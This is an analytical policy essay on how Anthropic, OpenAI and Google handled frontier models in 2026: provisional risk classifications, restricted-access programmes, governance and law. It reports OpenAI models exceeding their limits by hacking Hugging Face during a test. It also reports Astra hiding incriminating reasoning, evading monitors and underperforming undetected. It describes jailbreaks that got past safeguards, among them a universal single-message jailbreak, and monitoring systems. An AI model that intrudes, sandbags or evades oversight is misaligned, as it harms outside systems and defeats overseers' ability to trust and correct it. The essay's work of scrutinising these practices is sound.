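Anthropic said it blocked so much biology because it worried about well-resourced attackers as well as novices, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. Its newest models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore planned a third arrangement for a small number of life scientists, with the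 biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones still on.

Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, a universal jailbreak of the public version would give an attacker much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted users. An outside bug bounty had found no such jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic aimed to make these jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it could detect them before anyone used them widely, but did not claim it could prevent them all. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days.

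### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

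According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

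If those comparisons are right, the reported bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran them itself, and they cover only one technique. A government that learns of a hole in the safeguards three days after launch can reasonably ask what else might get through it. Anthropic called the shutdown "a misunderstanding", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

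The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

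Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It presented these as its own commitments and did not describe them as conditions for lifting the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce".

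Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards. The government approved it for a set of US organisations on 26 June, presumably because Anthropic already knew who they were. Anthropic could not tell which users of the public version the order covered. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. Such checks would let a company restrict part of a service without closing it, but millions of ordinary users would have to give up some privacy.

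### Danger before any release

All of these arrangements place controls on customers, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models did harm when no customer was involved. During a test of hacking ability, they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of this until a week later. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, already one of OpenAI's leading models, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. The break-in was one of a series of unauthorised hacks over the summer involving the company's 5.6 models, according to CyberScoop, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

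OpenAI later tested the safeguards it had been using on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. If so, the model posed less risk to outside organisations when customers used it than when OpenAI tested it internally. This is partly because good testing practice involves removing a model's refusals and filters. A model may therefore be least restrained during a dangerous-capability test, when the test environment has to contain it.

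OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run or other use in which a model could operate tools. It had concentrated on the activities it considered riskiest: internal use of its frontier models and their main reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

After the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then restored this work piece by piece under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. The new rules require stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code, and network barriers that should withstand a single breach.

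A new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. When it finds a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it watches. An increase of that size could tempt a company racing to train its next model to skip the monitoring, which is a reason to make it compulsory.

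The incident exposed a weakness in frameworks that tie protections to public release. OpenAI's rule for large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability may not cover a test that lasts only a few hours or days. For models at Astra's level, OpenAI now considers both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and it considers the second risk during development as well as at release.

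### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced its first doubts about Astra within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. Astra had played no part in it.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out Critical in cybersecurity, and pauses Astra work that does not meet its new security requirements |
| 18 August | Many Astra tasks remain paused, as does OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run |
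| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI names Astra its first Critical model |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins a limited rollout under the name GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after it reached its preliminary conclusion. It announced isolated test environments, tighter limits on tools and networks, better protection of the weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent.

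By September the evidence on cyberattacks was much more direct than anything developers had on biological weapons. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had known about. In trials led by experts, the model also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many hardened systems without a person guiding each step.

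Version 2 of the framework called for halting development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused only part of the work, and it restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra four days before it classified the model as Critical. The company said the run now met new safety and security requirements. That may satisfy the rule, but OpenAI had set out those requirements in a series of announcements, and outsiders had no published Critical standard to check them against.

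OpenAI withheld the most dangerous functions from the public version of GPT-6 Astra. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that this version could do defensive work such as reviewing code for security but would not create exploits. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme would get access first, followed by paying ChatGPT users and software developers "in the coming days". At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work.

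Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters back up the model's own refusals. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. A separate monitor can stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions, and OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security.

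OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour seen in July. It gave the models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to evade the monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded. It could also deliberately underperform in a test without being detected. Astra may well behave better than Sol, as OpenAI's tests suggest, but its misbehaviour may be harder to detect.

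The staggered rollout annoyed customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised wider access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Every staged release meets some pressure to widen access, which is a reason to decide in advance what evidence will justify the next stage. OpenAI had published the order in which groups would get access to Astra, but not the evidence it would require before moving from one group to the next.

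### Access in October and November

By 29 September, Astra was also powering dots, OpenAI's new always-on agents, according to an update to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2026). It is less clear when, or how far, the company opened Astra's advanced cyber functions to more defenders. On 5 November, it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialised model that outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks.

Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reported that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, up from High for its predecessor, and offered it first to selected security partners and trusted defenders. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. In a test like the one based on the July incident, the model stayed within its permitted scope 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. At that rate, it would exceed its scope in about seven of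 every 10,000 such tasks, so a widely used version would need monitoring as well as good training.

Anthropic moved from inviting organisations towards letting them apply for access. By mid-November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* described two verification programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists, through which vetted organisations could apply for the newest Mythos model. Security teams could also apply for advanced cyber functions on Claude Opus 5.5, a model in the company's ordinary range. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored higher than the restricted Mythos 5.1 on both listed cybersecurity tests and on a protein design test. Restricting a model therefore works only for a limited time, because abilities that a company first reserves for vetted users soon appear in its mainstream products, where only the safeguards keep them from the public.

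### Who benefits from restricted access

The first organisations to get these models tend to be large and well connected. The Hacker News (2026) listed Accenture, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, IBM and Palo Alto Networks among the early users of GPT-5.6-Cyber. Starting with such firms makes sense because a flaw repaired by a major supplier protects all its customers. But OpenAI also lets approved partners build its restricted models into the security products and services they sell. Their customers gain protection without being vetted themselves, while a competing security firm that OpenAI has not approved loses business for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. Published admission criteria and a route of appeal would make this arrangement easier to defend.

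The developers also profit from scarcity, and some of their restrictions serve purposes other than safety. Anthropic limited Fable 5 on subscription plans because it expected more demand than its computers could handle. Its filter against distillation may keep dangerous abilities away from careless developers, and it certainly protects Anthropic from competitors. But Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model when it held back Mythos Preview, and it more than halved the price when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Profit may well influence the details of the policy, but it does not convincingly explain the whole.

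Smaller defenders object to the limits on Daybreak Blue, the programme's basic tier. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that these limits leave them worse off than attackers, who can strip the safeguards from freely downloadable models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) helps to explain why. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced work, such as developing a chain of exploits. It completed 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, because that tier removes the outer filters but not the model's training to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in the higher tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

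A low score on the test does not make Blue useless, because OpenAI intends the tier for common tasks such as code review and malware analysis, and the test covers much riskier requests. But a small team that must prove a flaw is real before anyone will repair it may get little help from Blue. OpenAI has offered defenders $1 billion in credits, according to the company's *Daybreak*. After attacks on American water systems, it also offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with access and technical help, and planned to extend its support to partner countries. Credits reduce the cost of access, but they do not help a defender whom OpenAI will not approve for the higher tier.

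Wider access would in turn make leaks more likely. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, a page from a news aggregator, links to a report that unauthorised users had reached Mythos. That is thin evidence of a breach, but the general risk is easy to calculate. Suppose each approved organisation has an independent 0.5% chance per year of letting an outsider in. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

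1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

or 22%. With 200, roughly the size of Glasswing after its expansion, it rises to 63%.

A leaked account does less damage than stolen weights because the developer can close it. OpenAI checks identities, requires individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, and accepts connections to its riskiest tools only from approved network addresses. Anthropic relies partly on storing traffic for 30 days, which helps it detect attacks spread over many requests. But eligible security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store none of their data may keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2 until a new system for monitoring data on customers' own infrastructure is ready.

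## How a provisional classification ends

A provisional classification can end in four ways. The developer can confirm that the model is over the threshold, clear the model and lift the protections, keep the protections indefinitely without reaching a finding, or rewrite its tiers so that nobody has to determine whether the model crossed the original threshold. So far, developers have mostly kept the protections and changed the thresholds.

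OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a developer confirming a provisional classification. OpenAI moved from not ruling out Critical to confirming it within weeks, before releasing the model. No developer appears to have confirmed that a model already on sale under provisional protections was over the threshold.

There seems to be no public case of a developer lifting the extra safeguards on a released model because later evidence showed they were unnecessary. Google DeepMind came closest when it decided, after launch, that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was below the critical capability level for CBRN weapons, but it did not announce removing the safeguards.

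Protections can remain in place after the question that prompted them is dropped, as happened with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic replaced the threshold nine months after the model's release without having published a finding on whether the model had reached it. Similarly, Anthropic dropped AI R&D-4, the threshold for doing a junior researcher's whole job, from its policy two weeks after publishing its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

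### What it would take to lift the protections

To clear a model that has saturated the written tests, a developer would have to show that novices with an unguarded copy and plenty of time gain little over novices without one. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives an idea of how large such a study would need to be. About 6.6% of its participants without AI completed the core tasks. Suppose that AI makes no difference, and that the developer wants an 80% chance of excluding a doubling of the success rate at the usual 95% confidence level. If p is the success rate without AI, each group needs roughly

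n ≈ 2 × (1 − p)/p × (2.8 / ln 2)²

people, where 2.8 allows for those two error rates. With p at 6.6%, that is about 460 in each group, or six times as many participants as the trial had. If the organisers chose easier tasks that 40% of people could do unaided, about 50 in each group would be enough. But easier tasks resemble weapons work less, so the result would be weaker grounds for removing the filters.

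A developer has little reason to pay for such a trial, because customers are moving to newer models by the time it produces results. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Lifting the filters on an old model would also save little, because they use little computing power and the developer needs them for its newer models anyway. The trial might show that the model is dangerous, and if it did not, the developer would still take the blame for any later misuse of the unfiltered version. Biologists would benefit most from a clearance, so a public research funder has a better reason to pay for the trial than the developer.

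Developers can get much of the same benefit by narrowing the filters. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. The company said the safeguards were as robust as before. The change helped scientists considerably, but Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks, which is far from a return to ASL-2.

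### From tiers to arguments

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made a final answer on CBRN-3 less important. Anthropic stopped defining further ASL tiers and now uses the term only for protections already in place. It said that a fixed list of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid".

Anthropic made its ASL-3 protections a minimum for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. It promises to maintain or improve those protections, with classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. It may change individual controls as long as the protections as a whole remain as strong. The threshold now covers only weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and no longer includes radiological or nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund noted in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*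 that the policy gives no reason for removing them.

Under the new policy, Anthropic also does not have to treat an uncleared model as though it were over the threshold. The policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. The argument can combine evidence that the model's abilities are limited with evidence that the safeguards work. A company with very good filters can therefore make its case without settling how dangerous the model would be without them. This is more sensible than insisting on a firm conclusion from saturated tests, but it gives outsiders no fixed standard for deciding when the company has clearly failed.

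Anthropic makes these arguments in its periodic Risk Reports. The August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case on misaligned models into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that Anthropic has considered the right threats. It also lists ways the case might fail, such as a sudden change in abilities as models grow.

The policy pairs the reports with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters that did at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran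 between April and September. This is some evidence that achievable goals get work done, although Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company can still pause development whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in external reviews. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and version 3.4, in July, changed the threshold for automated AI research.

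### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's system cards now assess biological risk in two parts. CB-1, the successor to CBRN-3, covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that would otherwise take rare specialists to develop.

| Model | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic treats the model as having the ability | Not crossed, but "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models |
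| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Anthropic treats the model as having the ability | Not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic judges that the model has the ability | Not crossed, with some uncertainty |

The change from "treat" to "judge" is the closest thing in biology to a confirmed threshold. It made no practical difference to the public, because Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as before. It also doesn't show whether Opus 4, a much weaker model, ever had the ability. A new model can also fall short of the threshold. In June, Anthropic believed, again with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

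The uncertainty has now moved up to CB-2, where much depends on the threshold's wording. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies, notes that the earlier version focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new version requires a model that can functionally replace world-leading specialists. This change, which Anthropic called a clarification, took effect two weeks before the company released Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", so it might well have met the earlier wording. The new definition does identify a clearer danger, since many tools help an expert team somewhat, but this is another threshold that Anthropic made harder to reach just as its models were approaching it.

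Under the new wording, evaluators must judge how far a model replaces expertise, and their results don't translate easily into a yes or no. In tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, participants had 16 hours for each of two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare earths. In each, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, the September model. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how novel its ideas were.

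The time saved is large, but it measures speed, and a team can work much faster without gaining an ability it lacked. The feasibility scores are more relevant to CB-2, and they support Anthropic's conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2. He also asked what higher number would have changed the answer, and doubted that this method would catch a dangerous model in advance if each model were only modestly better than the last.

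Under the old policy, crossing CBRN-4 could have obliged Anthropic to stop, but crossing CB-2 would not. Evaluators therefore have less reason to avoid finding that a model has crossed the threshold, and the public has less assurance about what would follow such a finding.

### The argument from collective action

In 2024, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. This was never quite an unconditional promise to pause, though many readers took it as one. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and that the second broadened this exception to cover situations where rivals were less careful.

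Anthropic's case for going further in version 3.0 has five premises:

1. The risk to society depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful ones set the pace.
3. The developer that pauses loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
4. One company may be unable to meet the requirements of the higher tiers on its own.
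5. Governments are unlikely to impose those requirements on everyone soon, partly because the evidence of danger is ambiguous.

Anthropic concluded that a company should commit alone only to what it can achieve alone, and press for the rest across the industry.

The total risk clearly depends on every developer, but whether a pause would increase it depends on how rivals respond. Suppose that a careful developer adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and that three rivals add 1 point each, for a total of 3.5. If the careful developer stops and its rivals become 10% more dangerous as they take over its customers, the total falls to 3.3 points. If they become 20% more dangerous, it rises to 3.6. Anthropic's argument holds only in something like the second case, and the policy contains no estimate of which is more likely.

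The length of the pause matters too. OpenAI suspended part of its work on Astra in August 2026 and still released the model in early September, so a pause of some weeks is evidently practical for a leading company. Hürriyet Daily News cites an Epoch AI estimate that freely available models trail closed ones by only about four months on average. A company that paused for several years would therefore do little to keep an ability out of circulation, though even four months could help people prepare defences.

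Anthropic's evidence that one company cannot meet the higher requirements is weaker than it looks. Its main example is RAND's fifth security level, which RAND considers unachievable for now. But the security that Anthropic moved from its own commitments to its industry recommendations is roughly RAND's fourth level. The fourth level may also be too expensive for a company racing against competitors, but RAND's view of the fifth level doesn't show that.

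Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, defended it mainly on other grounds. He thought the old rules distorted the company's judgement, because finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, with little benefit to the public. He said he felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not believe the company had made unreasonable decisions. In his view, the ASL-3 deployment standard had worked because it was difficult but achievable, whereas the goals for ASL-4 were too remote to give staff much to work towards. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

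This testimony is valuable because a rule that penalizes honest findings would likely create the pressure he describes. If evaluators felt pushed towards reassuring conclusions before February 2026, readers also have reason to give those conclusions somewhat less weight.

Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI writing in their own names, at first reacted badly to the new policy but then warmed to it. They thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would weaken their promises without adding anything in return. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it had invoked the old exception instead, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk its own model added. They preferred that Anthropic acknowledge the constraint openly, and they valued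 the Risk Reports especially because these cover models the company uses internally.

They also used Anthropic's collective action argument against it, writing that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should have been campaigning harder for it. They added that Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on its rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. These criticisms are fair, because neither promise would make Anthropic fall behind its rivals.

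### Promises that depend on competitors

Instead of the general commitment, version 3.4 has an appendix that makes Anthropic's duty to delay depend on its competitors. The appendix mostly covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Delay required? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes that it has a significant lead |
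| There is strong evidence that all rivals with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Rivals are close behind and some lack strong protections | Only its ordinary plans | No, though it may choose to pause |

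The last row describes a race with careless rivals, which is probably when the danger to the world would be greatest. Finding that a model had crossed CB-2 would not require a delay in any row, because the duty to delay depends on the threshold for AI research.

Uncertainty now also has the opposite effect. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to add protections if it could not tell whether a model was dangerous. The appendix does not require it to delay if it cannot tell whether its rivals are far behind or well protected, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

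OpenAI's framework instead starts from a required set of safeguards. The company may reduce them in response to a less careful rival only under strict conditions, including that it stays more protective than that rival.

If a competitor released a model that helped novices make known biological weapons, with only light filters, OpenAI could weaken its own filters on those conditions. Anthropic would break its promise to keep protections at ASL-3 strength whatever others do if it did the same, so its new policy is firmer on this danger. OpenAI's policy is firmer on paper for more advanced dangers, because the default is to stop until the company has adequate safeguards. But OpenAI had not specified those safeguards when Astra became its first Critical model, so the promise was hard to test.

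### A threshold met in November

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market launch, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared successive versions of the filing and found that in the previous one, eight days earlier, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

A company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. Version 3.4 had narrowed the second condition so that Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools were speeding up research but other factors were slowing it enough to keep overall progress level. The company based its November finding on expectations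 about future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had written in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

This supports Karnofsky's defence. Under version 2.2, a similar finding would have required ASL-4 security, which Anthropic never defined, so the company might have had to stop just before it sold its shares. Under version 3.4, it could rely on a forecast to report that it had met the threshold, without waiting for proof.

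Little now follows automatically from such a finding. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for suspicious behavior, do ambitious security research, and run more alignment tests. These measures would make it harder for a person or a model to tamper with the research unnoticed, but none of them requires a slower pace. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". It did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

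Critics thought Anthropic was going ahead despite its own warnings. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed a statement, published the day before the launch, highlighting the company's risk-taking. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, had led the campaign. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, feared that public shareholders would add to the pressure to stay ahead. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to less constrained rivals, which gives some support to that fear.

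The charge that Anthropic weakened its commitments as they began to constrain it is largely right about its promises for future models. The company dropped or reworded several thresholds when its models were near them, and it withdrew its general commitment to pause before it had to decide whether to honour it. But it kept the protections already in place and in some respects improved them. More changes may follow, because the prospectus also discussed possible updates to the policy "to keep humans in control of frontier model development".

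## Who can check the decision

When Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, no outsider had to confirm the finding. Developers write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. Whether anyone can correct a bad decision depends on who else sees the evidence, how early, and what they can do in response.

### Decisions inside the company

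At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide how it affects development and release. Version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy required them to share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Version 3.4 requires them only to share the decision promptly after approving the report.

The board and the trust must explicitly approve going ahead in one case, when the argument for it depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. This gives them a real veto over decisions based on an argument that a company under competitive pressure could easily misuse. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument plays a "major role", and the two officers who sign the report are well placed to call it minor.

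The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy where its wording is unclear, and receives reports that the company has broken it. The officer could therefore be handling a complaint about their own decision. To prevent this, Anthropic lets staff report anonymously and to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, one of the recipients must be a board member. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted Risk Report, which makes it harder to leave out an awkward result. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

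At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper testing. Members serve one-year terms, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. A board committee can review the leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse those decisions. Formally, OpenAI's board has broader power than Anthropic's policy gives its board, but OpenAI does not require its board to examine a release beforehand. Any employee can report a possible breach or ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, within limits for sensitive information.

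Google describes its governance structure in three sentences. They do not mention a channel for staff to report a breach, though the company may well have one. They also omit the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so a reader cannot tell whether the next model would go through the same review.

### Testers and reviewers from outside

Outside testers usually need an invitation from the developer. OpenAI's framework provides for independent tests if the company thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. Google involves outsiders "where required or appropriate".

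OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows what early access can involve. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model's hacking ability before release and used it to find new flaws in software. The UK AI Security Institute received a version with OpenAI's safety monitor switched on. After about ten hours of manual work, it had a universal jailbreak that needed only a single message. With 200 attempts at each forbidden request, the jailbreak worked at least once on 77.8% of them. If all the requests were equally hard, the success rate per attempt would be

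1 − (1 − 0.778)^(1/200) ≈ 0.0075

or about 0.75%. An attacker would typically need many attempts, which gives the company a chance to notice the account.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that new universal jailbreaks would be hard to find, and that it could still detect and ban people who used them. Its own red-teamers had found six complete universal jailbreaks, which it described as "not blocking". Releasing the model may have been reasonable, but the decision was OpenAI's to make because its framework gives government testers no veto.

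In June 2026 the US government halted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but only after their launch, and it used export controls instead of a procedure for approving models.

Reviewers can also assess a developer's written argument, as METR did with Anthropic's trial sabotage report on Claude Opus 4. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires that such reviewers have no financial interest in the company and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve them. They receive an almost unredacted Risk Report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days and to say whether its redactions were fair, but it doesn't promise to delay a release until they have finished.

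Anthropic must obtain a review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reader would need to assess the risk. The trust can also request a review. Williams and Freund considered these conditions narrow. The rule has a further gap, because a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the research threshold. Anthropic based its November finding on future models and the overall pace of progress, so it could have met the threshold without having a model that the review rule covers.

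Risk Reports appear every three to six months, and each covers the models that were public on a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released just after that date could be public for about seven months before a report covered it. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis at release if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the rule requiring outside review does not cover that analysis.

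In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, third-party staff who would work inside the companies. These evaluators could see tests a developer never publishes and raise concerns before a launch. To prevent a bad release, they would also need the right to delay it, or at least to publish their objections without the company's consent.

People without special access may not know which model they are using. Gallagher describes a case from February 2026 in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises. Google had released an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the group asked about new risk tests, a spokesperson said the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing tests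 applied. Google later said it had run additional safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, the public had used the new model for a week while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, but leaves developers to choose their own capability thresholds and safeguards. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version, with reasons, within 30 days. Developers must not mislead the public about their compliance, although the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in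 the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not specify what a developer must do when it cannot rule out a dangerous capability in a model. A company has to treat such a model as dangerous only if it promised to in its framework, which means the law constrains careful companies more than vague ones.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them, as Gallagher notes. The European Union's AI Act sets one threshold itself. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The threshold determines which developers have extra duties, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular model could help someone build a weapon. Developers that sign the accompanying Code of Practice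 define their own tiers of risk.

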